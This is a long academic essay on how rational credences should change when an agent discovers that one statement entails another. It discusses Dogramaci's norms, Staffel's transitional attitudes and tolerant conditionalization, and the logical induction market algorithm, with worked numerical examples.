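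### What decides whether p falls or q rises

Dogramaci compares the choice to one people face with ordinary beliefs. Someone who believes p and learns that p entails q may infer q, but if she has strong reasons against q, she should give up p instead. He says he cannot state in general when to do which, and suspects that nobody can. It depends on where the strength of her evidence lies, and he admits that "strength" is a metaphor he doesn't know how to make precise.

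The admission is reasonable when one credence is clearly better supported than the other. If her 0.4 in q rests on a long record of readings and her 0.6 in p on a hunch, she should reason from not-q, and if the support is reversed, she should reason from p. But most cases lie in between, and for those she needs a number. Bayesians can at least say that the number depends on her prior credences in the right set of worlds, whereas Dogramaci's agent has only a list of permissible calculations and her own judgement about which to trust.

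Under these rules, a proof can also settle an agent's credences less than an observation does, though one might expect it to settle them at least as much. Dogramaci deliberately phrases the third norm without mentioning logic, so that it covers any way of knowing that p is not true without q. If an observation teaches the agent this and nothing else, and she conditionalizes, as Dogramaci permits, she must end with credence 0.375 in p and 0.625 in q. If she learns the same thing from a proof, she may adopt almost any credences that respect the entailment.

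The gap is clearer with old evidence. Suppose she has already read the instrument, so her credences are 0.6 in p and 1 in q. When she then derives q from p, her credence in q is already at least as high as her credence in p, and she has no credence in "p and not-q" to remove. She therefore satisfies all four norms without changing anything. Jeffrey's rule, by contrast, raises her credence in p to 0.79, and Garber's raises it to 0.83. Physicists in 1915 did become more confident in general relativity. Dogramaci's rules could accommodate such an increase only with an addition that lets her reassess how well p accounts for what she already knows.

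Dogramaci's framework has an advantage here over Jeffrey's, which needs a record of earlier credences. He holds that rational reasoners can forget the premises behind a conclusion and still rationally hold it. But if the agent has forgotten what her credence in p rested on, she may no longer know whether it rested partly on q's being true. She then cannot safely count q in p's favour.

### Whether static or dynamic norms come first

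Probabilism is a *static* norm, since it concerns a person's credences at one time, however she arrived at them. Dogramaci's four norms are *dynamic*, since they govern how she revises her credences by reasoning. Dogramaci thinks the dynamic norms explain whatever static norms are true. For example, one static norm is that someone who can know that q follows from p should not believe p and disbelieve q. He explains this by two requirements on her reasoning. She should infer q from p when she has no reason against q, and she should infer not-p when she has sufficient reason for not-q.

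The philosopher Declan Smithies suggested to Dogramaci that the static norms might instead explain the dynamic ones. Some way of reasoning must lead a person to satisfy the static norms, and perhaps the dynamic norms only tell her to reason in some such way. Dogramaci replies that a person could satisfy a static norm through a bizarre train of thought that nobody would call rational. The dynamic norms require particular ways of reasoning, so they entail the static norms, but the static norms do not entail them.

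The reply works well for belief, where the routes are few and familiar. It is weaker for credences, because the norm for entailment leaves both the direction and the size of the change to the agent. The norm adds to "have no more credence in p than in q" only that she should get there because she knows that p entails q. Smithies could accept that addition as a general requirement to hold credences for good reasons, and still regard the static norm as basic. In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, Dogramaci starts from static requirements and looks for rules that would help people meet them. He takes this method from John Broome, who says that correct rules have a "grounding in requirements of rationality". Broome's phrase fits Smithies's view that the static requirements are basic better than it fits Dogramaci's view, though starting from the requirements may be only a convenient way to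 find the rules.

The static and dynamic norms also differ in timing. Suppose the agent finishes her derivation at noon with credences of 0.6 in p and 0.4 in q. She violates the static norm at noon, but she violates the dynamic norm only if she then fails to revise. So the dynamic norm entails the static one only if revision takes no time. This difference hardly matters for a single step but matters a good deal when there are many.

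### Long chains of easy steps

Dogramaci points out that a duty to accept whatever follows by one simple step would, applied repeatedly, require omniscience about first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"). Respecting every obvious entailment led to much the same result in the first section, and Dogramaci's own norms have to avoid it.

The rules avoid part of this problem because they apply only to entailments that a person is in a position to know. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to A₁₀, and a person has credence 0.9 in A₁ and 0.4 in A₁₀. If she has never thought about the statements in between, she is not in a position to know that A₁ entails A₁₀, so no norm applies. Knowing A₁ lets her come to know A₂, and once she knows A₂ she can come to know A₃, but at the start she is not in a position to know A₁₀.

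Now suppose that she considers all ten statements. Dogramaci's third norm then applies to every neighbouring pair, so her credence in A₁₀ must again be at least as high as her credence in A₁. This seems fair if she has the statements in front of her in order, because she is looking at a proof. It seems less fair if they are shuffled or are the clues of a puzzle, because she may understand and be interested in all of them without having noticed which ones to put together.

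One possible solution is that the norm applies only when she considers two statements *together*, as Dogramaci says about Linda. Ten statements make 45 pairs, so she could consider every statement and still have compared only a few pairs. But if she compares the nine neighbouring pairs one after another, adjusting her credences for one pair can undo an adjustment she made for another. Suppose her credences are 0.6 in p, 0.5 in a lemma r and 0.4 in q. She might raise her credence in r to 0.6 to match p, then lower it to 0.4 to match q, which leaves her credence in p too high again. A dynamic norm can require her to keep adjusting, but under the corresponding static norm, which Dogramaci also endorses, she is irrational until she has finished.

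Elga and Rayo have a more systematic answer. They give one person several sets of credences and require coherence only locally. As her attention shifts, successive batches of obvious logical information become available to her, so she never has to respect the whole chain at once. Dogramaci finds their proposal sensible and expects that one could combine it with his, though doing so would probably mean giving up his static norms as requirements on the whole person.

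Interest raises a similar difficulty. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true ought, it seems, to be interested in any lemma that would help her prove it. If each lemma follows by a simple step from what she already accepts, she must accept each in turn, and finally the theorem itself. Dogramaci can reply that before the mathematician has the proof, she cannot tell which of countless simple consequences will help, so she has no special reason to be interested in the right ones.

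On this view, Watson is not irrational if he fails to solve Moriarty's puzzle, however much depends on it. Dogramaci denies that "Calculate faster!" is a norm of rationality. Pettigrew, who applies Good's theorem on the value of information, would criticise Watson if he had an hour to spare and did not start thinking. Pettigrew's answer seems better for Watson, since lives depend on the solution and he would lose little by thinking. Dogramaci's answer suits Kelly, who has only one obvious step left to work out.

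### Proofs that might contain a mistake

All four norms depend on what a person can know, so they apply only when her reasoning is good enough for knowledge. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's theorem contained an error, so the listeners it convinced did not know the theorem on that basis, and the first norm did not require them to be certain of it. If they became certain anyway, learning of the error would remove their justification. Pettigrew's agent would find it harder to recover, because she has permanently eliminated worlds.

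But anyone can make a mistake in a long derivation, and Christensen argues that awareness of this should usually keep people from being certain. Dogramaci concedes that he has no reply. He suggests that the objection may rule out both certainty and knowledge but not rational high credences. In that case the objection would affect more than the first norm, because if the agent in the common example cannot know that p entails q, the third norm does not apply to her either. She could be 90 per cent sure of her derivation, and none of the four norms would apply to her.

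Garber's rule extends to this case, because the agent can apply Jeffrey conditionalization to the sentence "p ⊢ q" and move her credence in it from 0.2 to 0.9. With the credences from the earlier table, she ends with about 0.73 in p and 0.84 in q. Dogramaci mentions that his norms could refer to what a person can rationally believe instead of what she can know, though he raises this option for a different problem, that of a deceived person who cannot know that she has hands. The change would make his norms apply to doubtful proofs. But the third norm would then require the agent to have no more credence in p than in q, whether she was 90 per cent sure of the derivation or had checked it a hundred times.

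## Reasoning from incoherent credences and unfinished reasoning: Staffel's view

Dogramaci's norms specify when an agent should revise her credences, but they usually leave the size of the change to her. They also give little guidance on the credences she holds before she has finished thinking. The philosopher Julia Staffel has written about both problems, starting with whether people can reason with credences at all.

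### Reasoning without new evidence

Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people cannot reason with credences, because it would take more conditionalizing than a human mind can manage. To conditionalize her credence in P on evidence E, a person needs a credence in "P and E". Harman calculated that to prepare for any combination of ten pieces of evidence, she would need credences in over a thousand such conjunctions for each statement that interested her.

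Staffel (2013), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, replies that people who reason with credences need not be conditionalizing. She takes reasoning to be forming or revising attitudes on the basis of other attitudes, and much of it uses no new evidence. In one of her examples, Franz believes that Hinz, Kunz or Waltraud will soon be his boss, and that Hinz and Kunz would promote him but Waltraud would not. He forms a credence of 2/3 that he will be promoted. He has combined opinions he already had, so he has no new statement to conditionalize on.

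Staffel also denies that a person must have conditional credences ready before the evidence arrives. Suppose someone has credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 that each of four horses will win, and then learns that the favourite will not. She can scale up the other three on the spot, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. In another example, a spectator at a motor race is 0.8 confident that Jenson Button will finish second, but her credence drops to 0.05 when she hears that he is short of fuel. Her earlier credences about the finishing order did not determine this figure, and she arrived at it from general knowledge of racing.

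This helps Garber in one way, since his agent needs a credence in the theory conditional on "p ⊢ q" and has probably never thought about it. But a reviewer pointed out to Staffel that the spectator may be inventing her new credence directly, without using a conditional one. Staffel's argument works either way, but this possibility is a bigger problem for Garber's rule. If the agent first thinks of the figure 0.75 after finishing the derivation, the rule would have fitted any other figure equally well.

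### How far a person is from coherence

The standard theory sorts credences into coherent and incoherent ones and provides no further account of the incoherent ones. Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, measures how incoherent they are and argues that people benefit from being less incoherent. She distinguishes three ways in which someone with incoherent credences might change them: revising existing credences without learning anything, adding a credence in a further statement without learning anything, or responding to new evidence.

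Discovering that p entails q is hard to place in this classification. If the agent has credences only in p and q, and we don't count a derivation as new evidence, she is revising her existing credences. If she follows Garber and also has a credence in "p ⊢ q", she is responding to evidence.

We can measure her incoherence by adding up the changes she would need to make to reach the nearest coherent credences. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, use this measure because it equals the largest sure loss that a bookmaker can inflict on her when no single bet has a stake above $1. In the common example, her credences of 0.6 in p and 0.4 in q are 0.2 away from coherence. At stakes of $100 her sure loss is therefore $20, the least she could lose on the pair of bets in the first section.

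### Repairing the common example

Suppose the agent wants to repair her credences by changing them as little as possible. If we measure change by ordinary distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the nearest pair in which p has no more credence than q is 0.5 in each. If we instead add up the sizes of the changes, every pair that gives p and q the same credence, from 0.4 to 0.6, is equally near.

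The result also depends on which credences we count. The agent has credences in the four combinations of p and q as well, and the 0.36 she gave to "p and not-q" must go to the other three. These are the nearest coherent credences on different choices:

| credences compared | measure of distance | nearest credence in p | nearest credence in q |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q only | ordinary distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
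| p and q only | sum of changes | any equal pair from 0.4 to 0.6 | same as p |
| four combinations | ordinary distance | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| four combinations | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| four combinations | sum of changes | from 0.24 to 0.6 | from 0.4 to 0.76 |

Minimizing ordinary distance adds 0.12 to each of the three remaining combinations. Minimizing Kullback–Leibler divergence, an information-theory measure based on the ratios between old and new credences, multiplies all three by the same factor. This is Pettigrew's deletion, and it illustrates a theorem that Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982: when credences are spread over a partition, conditionalizing means moving to the nearest coherent credences by this measure. If distance is the plain sum of changes, every way of sharing out the 0.36 is equally near, including Jeffrey's first step, which moves all of it to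 "p and q". So we can't use the instruction to change as little as possible to choose between the rival rules until we have chosen a measure and a list of statements.

The repair to 0.5 in each has the advantage that these credences are closer to the truth than the agent's original ones in all three remaining cases, as the table of inaccuracies in the discussion of Pettigrew showed. Deletion doesn't guarantee this. If p and q are both true or both false, the credences it gives, 0.375 and 0.625, have an inaccuracy of 0.53, against 0.52 for her original credences. But 0.5 in each has the same drawback here as under Dogramaci's norms, because it leaves her with no credence in "not-p and q".

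Staffel would not tell the agent to adopt it. In a passage from her book that Jackson quotes in *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel calls her account "an evaluative theory" and says that it cannot answer questions about how particular irrational thinkers should change their credences. It measures how far off the agent was. Staffel's paper with De Bona gives a further reason, which is that moving to the nearest coherent credences is a conservative choice for people who have no idea where their incoherence came from. Someone who finds the particular mistake should correct it, even if that means a larger change. The agent in the common example knows exactly where her mistake is, because she had credence 0.36 in a combination that cannot occur.

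Jackson finds this restraint disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers. Staffel regards advice on how to improve as largely a matter for psychology and teaching. Jackson answers that moral philosophers look for norms that guide action without first studying how to teach children to behave, and epistemologists could do the same. The common example supports Jackson, because how the agent should redistribute the 0.36 is not a question about human psychology, and the distance measure doesn't answer it.

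### Rules built for coherent agents

Staffel (2017) argues in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* that a person with incoherent credences does not always get the best outcome by reasoning from them as an ideal agent would, just as following ideal rules of practical reasoning can have disastrous results for people who are not ideal.

The common example is an extreme case. When p entails q, a coherent agent can safely find her credence in "q and not-p" by subtracting her credence in p from her credence in q. If our agent does this before repairing her credences, she gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, but a credence can't be negative.

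Staffel's alternative is for an agent who adds a credence to choose one that does not increase her total incoherence. One always exists, because she can take any of the nearest coherent sets of credences and use its value for the new proposition. Here that value is 0, since the nearest coherent pairs all give p and q equal credence. If she has credences only in p and q and instead adds a credence of 0.16 in "q and not-p", her distance from coherence rises from 0.2 to 0.36. With Staffel's method, a bookmaker can win no more from her than before, but in this case the method makes her certain, for no good reason, that q is not true without p.

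New evidence raises the same problem. De Bona and Staffel imagine two people, Jane and Clara, who both have credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. These credences are incoherent because the first two should add up to 0.9, the credence in B, but they add up to 0.8. Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A if she learns B, and Clara plans to have 0.3. Both would end up coherent, but Jane's plan fits better with their original credences, which were equal for "A and B" and "not-A and B".

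The textbook calculation is incoherent here, because dividing 0.4 by 0.9 gives a credence of 0.44 in both A and not-A, and these sum to less than 1. De Bona and Staffel instead propose finding the nearest coherent credences and conditionalizing those, which they call *tolerant conditionalization*. For Jane and Clara, this permits any credence in A from 4/9 to 5/9. Clara's plan falls outside this range and raises her greatest sure loss from 10 cents to 23 cents when stakes are at most $1.

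They also give a case in which the textbook division makes things worse. If the credence in not-B is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the nearest coherent credences are unique and give A a credence of 0.5 conditional on B. Someone who instead plans to adopt the textbook result of 4/9 on learning B increases her greatest sure loss from 10 cents to about 14.

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic objects to the ideal of approximating coherence because ordinary updating can make an agent less coherent. If Jane divides by 0.9 when she learns B, her distance from coherence rises from 0.10 to 0.11. If she learns not-B, she ends up with credence 0 in both conjunctions and is coherent. How rational she is afterwards therefore depends on which of the two happened to be true. De Bona and Staffel respond by keeping the ideal and replacing the update rule with tolerant conditionalization, which gives her coherent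 credences whatever she learns.

But the new rule's results also depend on which statements we count. Suppose our agent has found the derivation, has not yet repaired her credences, and is about to read the instrument. If we count only her credences in p and q, each of the nearest coherent pairs gives p and q the same credence. "Not-p and q" then gets zero credence, so on reading that q is true she should become certain of the theory. If we also count her credences in the four combinations, the nearest coherent credences all keep the 0.16 in "not-p and q" and divide the 0.36 between "p and q" and "neither". She may then end with any credence in p from 0.6 to 0.79. The two ends of this range are the values that deletion and Jeffrey's rule gave when she observed q. De Bona and Staffel describe tolerant conditionalization as having practical benefits, not as a requirement, which seems right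 given how widely its results vary.

### Credences held during a proof

In the cases so far, the agent has finished her derivation. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel considers people who have not. Una, a beginning logic student, has to decide whether a formula is a tautology. She starts with credence 0.5 that it is. Writing out the truth table raises her credence only to 0.8, because she is not sure she did it correctly. She then proves the formula by another method and becomes virtually certain.

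Staffel calls the credences of 0.5 and 0.8 *transitional attitudes*. A person holds such attitudes towards possible answers to a question before she has finished working out how her evidence bears on it. Una's final credence is a *terminal attitude*, the conclusion of her reasoning. If she later suspects an error and reopens the question, that credence becomes transitional again.

People tend to keep their conclusions until they learn something new or begin to doubt their reasoning, and they readily assert them, act on them and use them to adjust their other opinions. But they expect a transitional credence to change as they go on thinking, and they mostly keep it out of their other reasoning. If Una ran out of time after the truth table, she would write "tautology" based on her credence of 0.8, but only because she had to answer.

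Bayesian norms fit Una's conclusion better than the credences that led to it. Like Dogramaci, Staffel accepts the requirement of credence 1 in a tautology as a claim about which credence Una has support for. But it would be absurd to require Una to hold that credence when she first reads the question, since she would have to guess.

Transitional credences can still be irrational. In another of Staffel's cases, Detective Fletcher inspects a murder scene that the killer has arranged to incriminate Fred. She becomes 90 per cent confident that Fred is guilty, then notices inconsistencies and drops to 2 per cent. If she had instead gone straight to 2 per cent by a policy of believing the opposite of what her evidence seemed to show, she would have reached the right number sooner, but it would have been a worse credence to hold at that stage than 90 per cent.

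Staffel, in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, says that a transitional attitude is rational when it meets three conditions:

- the person is using a permissible method to settle the question;
- the attitude suits the evidence she has considered so far and the way she has processed it;
- she holds the attitude on the basis of that evidence and that processing.

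Staffel calls the definition schematic, and it does not yield numbers. Pettigrew's rule could supply some of them. The student in his example becomes more confident in Peirce's law with each row of the truth table, so her credence reflects how far she has got. But the student is certain of the law after the last row, whereas Una stops at 0.8 because she might have filled in a row wrongly. To represent Una, Pettigrew's rule would need more worlds, in which her table contains a mistake.

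Doubt can also send someone who has finished reasoning back to the transitional stage. Claire and Mallory split a restaurant bill, and Claire correctly works out that each owes $25, while Mallory gets $27. Claire knows that one of them has made a mistake, so perhaps she should now give each answer about equal credence. It wouldn't be sensible to stop there, because simple arithmetic has a definite answer and she can redo the sum. On Staffel's view, the disagreement removes her justification for holding $25 as a conclusion, and her divided credences are rational only while she is working towards a new conclusion.

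### Half a proof

Suppose the agent in the common example plans to derive q from p through a lemma r, and has shown that p entails r but not yet that r entails q. She hasn't ruled out "p and not-q", so she can't delete it, and she has no reason yet to bring her credence in p below her credence in q. But she should probably be more confident than before that p entails q.

Starting from the credences in the discussion of Garber's rule, she might raise her confidence in the implication from 0.2 to 0.5. Jeffrey conditionalization then gives her credences of 0.66 in p and 0.59 in q. If she finishes the proof, these rise to 0.75 and 0.9, the same values she would have reached without the intermediate step. If instead the second half of the proof looks hopeless and her confidence in the implication returns to 0.2, her credences in p and q return to 0.6 and 0.4.

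An update rule may not need to be limited to conclusions. Staffel observes that reasoners insulate their transitional credences, and she attributes this to the wasted effort of updating everything on an opinion that is about to change. She does not claim that updating on transitional credences is always wrong, and the calculation above suggests that it is harmless when the update is reversible. Deleting worlds is not reversible, so an agent should delete only those she has actually ruled out, though she may rule some out in the middle of a proof.

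An agent who doesn't update until she finishes reasoning would sometimes make worse decisions. Suppose that, halfway through, she has to accept or decline a bet that costs $50 and returns $100 if q is true. She would decline it at her old credence of 0.4 and accept it at 0.59. If she has good reason for her credence of 0.5 in the implication, she should accept, which she can do only if she lets her unfinished reasoning affect her credence in q. Staffel allows people to act on transitional credences when they have no time to finish. But a bookmaker can then exploit any incoherence in those credences as easily as in the credences people conclude with, so the argument for the probability axioms seems to retain some force before the reasoning ends.

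### Whether unfinished reasoning needs norms of its own

One could argue that Una gains evidence as she thinks, and that her truth table is part of it. Her credence of 0.8 would then be what her evidence supports at that point, and every transitional attitude would be an ordinary conclusion from the evidence so far. It would also seem natural to treat a proof as something learned, as Garber and Pettigrew do.

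Staffel objects that this erases the difference between having evidence and seeing what it shows. On this view, Fletcher would be wrong to say that the evidence never really pointed to Fred. Her evidence would also have supported no answer, or only a neutral one, before she began to think. But we usually suppose that we can tell what someone's evidence supports even if she has never considered the question. Staffel grants that reasoning may sometimes create evidence and rejects only the claim that it always does.

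Her objection is stronger for Fletcher than for Una. Fletcher's clues pointed away from Fred all along, and Fletcher had overlooked this. Una's completed truth table is also a physical object that she can inspect, and her 0.8 partly reflects how reliable she thinks her work is. Her reliability is an ordinary empirical question, and her past marks could be evidence about it. A theory of logical learning may therefore need to count the finished table as evidence about the formula, even if it does not count every thought as evidence.

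Jackson questions the other part of Staffel's account, the claim that people have support for credence 1 in every tautology. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel compares a student who gives an unfamiliar tautology credence 0.5 with one who gives it credence 1 without having worked it out. On Staffel's view, the first student holds her credence rationally but lacks support for it, while the second has support for hers but does not hold it rationally. Jackson notes that philosophers usually think nobody can hold an attitude rationally without support for it. She also doubts that a person's evidence can support something the person could never work out, even with unlimited time.

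The notion of a transitional attitude answers part of this. Staffel can say that the first student's 0.5 is rational as a stage in her reasoning, under a norm that does not require it to match her total evidence. Staffel acknowledges that having separate norms for conclusions and for unfinished reasoning is a serious drawback. She defends the separation by considering how a single standard would apply to Fletcher. If both Fletcher's early 90 per cent credence that Fred is guilty and her later 2 per cent credence are rational by that standard, its defenders have to explain why she may tell her colleagues at the end that he is innocent but may not tell them at the beginning that he is guilty.

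A reviewer suggested to Staffel that the explanation lies in a further credence, Fletcher's confidence that her present credence is the right one for her evidence. The less confident she is, the less she should rely on it. This has some appeal, since an agent who expects more thinking to change her mind already has a reason to postpone a decision, by Good's theorem on the value of information. It would explain, without a second set of norms, why she should be cautious about acting. But we would still need to explain why 90 per cent was the reasonable credence for Fletcher to begin with, and we cannot do that by applying probabilism to her total evidence.

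The boundary between the two roles also causes a problem. Staffel thinks that it is not sharp, and that a person has finished when she has completed whatever procedure she was using. A less careful student than Una might draw the same truth table, arrive at the same 0.8 and consider herself done. Her credence is then a conclusion, and by Bayesian standards it should have been 1. Una's 0.8 is rational because she means to check it, even though both students have the same table and the same doubts about it. By these standards, a student could make her 0.8 irrational merely by deciding not to check it. Staffel leaves room for less demanding standards for conclusions, which might excuse the careless student.

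## How a logical inductor's prices change when a theorem is proved

The rules so far give little guidance on how confident an agent should be in an implication before she has a proof of it. Garber leaves her credence in "p ⊢ q" up to her, and Staffel's conditions on unfinished reasoning do not yield numbers. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, raise this objection to proposals like Hacking's, which relax the probability axioms until someone proves the implication. Their own theory has no rule for responding to a discovery. It treats credences as prices in a market that runs forever, and requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents this theory as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

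### Prices, proofs and worlds

On each day n, the market gives every sentence φ of a formal language a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 0.4 represents a credence of 0.4. Anyone may buy or sell shares, including fractional ones, at the day's prices. Someone who sells a share they don't own receives the price now and owes $1 if the sentence is true.

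A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on, where Dₙ contains the theorems proved by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.

A *world* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is *propositionally consistent* with Dₙ if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". As in Garber's system, equations and sentences that begin with "every" count as atoms, so a world can make "1 + 1 = 2" false until the deductive process rules that out. These worlds resemble Pettigrew's personally possible ones, but we can say which of them remain without a theory of a person's mental processes. Only finitely many sentences matter each day, and a computer can check which truth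 assignments to them fit Dₙ.

A *trader* is a rule that determines, for each day, how many shares of each of finitely many sentences to buy or sell. These amounts may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot cause a sudden jump in the amounts. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its instructions for day n in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n².

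A trader can make money without any information about which sentences are true. One example from Garrabrant and colleagues compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in an amount equal to the difference in price. This trader makes money whenever the two prices differ.

### What it means to exploit the prices

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day t, the trader has by then spent 0.5t dollars on t shares, which is the most it ever risks. From that day on, every share is worth $1 in every remaining world, so each new purchase gains another 50 cents and the trader's total gains grow without limit.

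To define this exactly, let Tᵢ be everything the trader acquires and gives up on day i, including cash. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of its total holdings after day n if W is the actual world. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of all the values

W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W propositionally consistent with Dₙ,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is some amount that the trader's losses never exceed in any world still open at the time. But however large a gain we name, on some day there is a world still open in which the trader has gained more than that.

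A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

A trader can profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the deductive process then adds "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the holdings are worth at least $10 even if neither is ever proved.

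In the sure-loss arguments in earlier sections, a single losing set of bets is a sign of irrationality. The logical induction criterion allows any number of losing bets, as long as no efficient trader can profit from them without limit. It therefore does not constrain the prices on any single day, so a market that sets every price to 0 on day 23 can still be a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, claims only a partial solution to the problem in its title.

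### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor by describing an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm builds a single trader that stands in for all the efficient ones, then finds prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm begins by listing the traders, each as a program paired with a polynomial. On day n it runs a trader's program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program produces valid instructions in that time, the algorithm uses them. Otherwise the trader places no order that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere in the list. The kth trader starts on day k, so the algorithm handles only finitely many each day.

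The algorithm then copies each trader once for every whole number b and caps that copy's losses at $b. Before the copy trades on day n, the algorithm calculates how much the copy could lose in the worst world consistent with Dₙ, and shrinks the order if the loss would exceed the cap. If on any earlier day m the original trader's net worth had fallen to −$b in some world consistent with Dₘ, the copy stops trading for good.

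The algorithm then combines all the copies into one trader, scaling the trades of the kth trader's $b copy by 2^(−k−b). The scaled budgets add up to $2, so the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any one copy could make unlimited gains, the combined trader could too.

Finally, the algorithm sets the day's prices. Any trial prices can be adjusted by raising each sentence's price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number it would sell, and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a *fixed point*, a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, the combined trader buys a sentence only if its price is $1 and sells one only if its price is $0, since any other order would have moved the price, and neither trade can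 make money in any world.

The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to a fixed point that the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever world is actual. The combined trader's total gain therefore never exceeds $1, so it cannot exploit the prices. It follows that no efficiently computable trader can.

This argument would fail without continuity. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. If a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 0.5 and sell one otherwise, it would place an order at every price, and no price would settle the market. A continuous trader must move gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither. In a comment on Yuan's introduction, Oscar Cunningham explains that a trader who wants to bet one way above 60 per cent and the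 other way below it must switch over some small interval around 60.

This algorithm uses the deductive process only for the traders' budgets. The limit on the combined trader's gains holds in every world, including those that earlier proofs have excluded, so the price-setting step does not use the proofs.

### When "if p then q" arrives

Now let p and q be sentences in the market's language, with prices of 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose that the deductive process adds "if p then q" today. Consider a trader with no previous holdings that buys a share of q for 40 cents and sells a share of p for 60 cents. This is the other side of the two bets from the first section, at a hundredth of the stakes, so the trader gains whatever the agent there would lose:

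| world | value before the proof | value after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| p and not-q | −$0.80 | no longer counts |
| not-p and q | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| neither | $0.20 | $0.20 |

The proof relaxes the budgets by removing the only world in which the trader loses. Suppose the trader tries to make the transaction ten times over. Yesterday it could have lost $8, so its copy with a budget of $1 would have made only an eighth of the trade, or 1.25 shares each way, and then stopped trading for good because the full trade exceeded its budget. Today the trade cannot lose money in any remaining world, so the same copy can make all of it.

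To profit from the implication, a trader must place the right orders. An order depends only on the day and the prices, but a program can make its own deductions within its time limit. The list includes every efficient program, so it even includes one with this theorem and the day of its proof written into it.

Each day, that program buys shares of q and sells the same number of shares of p. The number equals the amount by which p's price exceeds q's, and the program does nothing if p's price is not higher. At prices of 0.6 for p and 0.4 for q, it trades 0.2 shares each way. It gains at least 20 cents on each pair of shares in every remaining world, or at least 4 cents that day. Because the program never loses money, a gap of 0.2 on infinitely many days would make its gains grow without limit, and it would exploit the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so a gap of that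 size can occur on only finitely many days after the proof. The same is true of any smaller positive gap.

The gap can recur on only finitely many days, but that number can be very large. In the algorithm, the combined trader never gains more than $1 and the other copies never lose more than $2, so the $1 copy of the kth trader cannot gain more than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. If our trader were 20th in the list, the limit would be about $6.3 million. At 4 cents a day, the gap could recur on as many as 157 million days without exceeding that limit. A program with a specific theorem written into it would probably come much later in the list, weakening the guarantee further. Other traders may close the gap sooner, but the proof does not depend on their doing so.

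The criterion also leaves open what the new prices are. In the algorithm, they come from solving the day's fixed point, with whatever orders the traders now place. We can see the effect in a toy market with three traders:

- The first buys 0.6 − P(p) shares of p, and sells when this number is negative.
- The second does the same with q, buying 0.4 − P(q) shares.
- The third buys 12 shares of q and sells 12 of p for every dollar by which p is dearer than q, but its budget keeps it out of the market until the proof arrives.

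Before the proof, the first two traders place no orders at prices of 0.6 for p and 0.4 for q, so those are the market's prices. After the proof, the orders cancel at 0.504 for p and 0.496 for q. If the first trader's orders were four times as large, the old prices would be the same, because that trader orders nothing at 0.6 whatever the size of its other orders. But the new prices would be 0.5625 for p and 0.55 for q. So two markets with the same prices can have different prices after the same theorem is proved.

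The new prices therefore cannot be calculated from the old prices and the theorem alone. They also depend on how strongly each trader would have resisted a change, which cannot be determined from the old prices. In the full algorithm, they depend as well on the whole history of prices, what each trader already holds, and orders for other sentences. In both toy markets, the price of p remains slightly above the price of q because the third trader's order shrinks along with the gap. In a logical inductor, the rest of the gap has to close on later days.

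### Prices that anticipate proofs

Prices can also move long before a proof arrives. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however hard they are to prove. The *provability induction* theorem states that in any logical inductor

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the deductive process will eventually refute every sentence in the sequence, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 0 instead.

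Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs but always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the axioms cannot prove this in general. For any particular input n, running the program to the end proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2. Because these claims are easy to write down, from some day onward the logical inductor's price on day n for the claim about input n is close to 1. The run that proves the claim might not finish until day 2ⁿ or far later.

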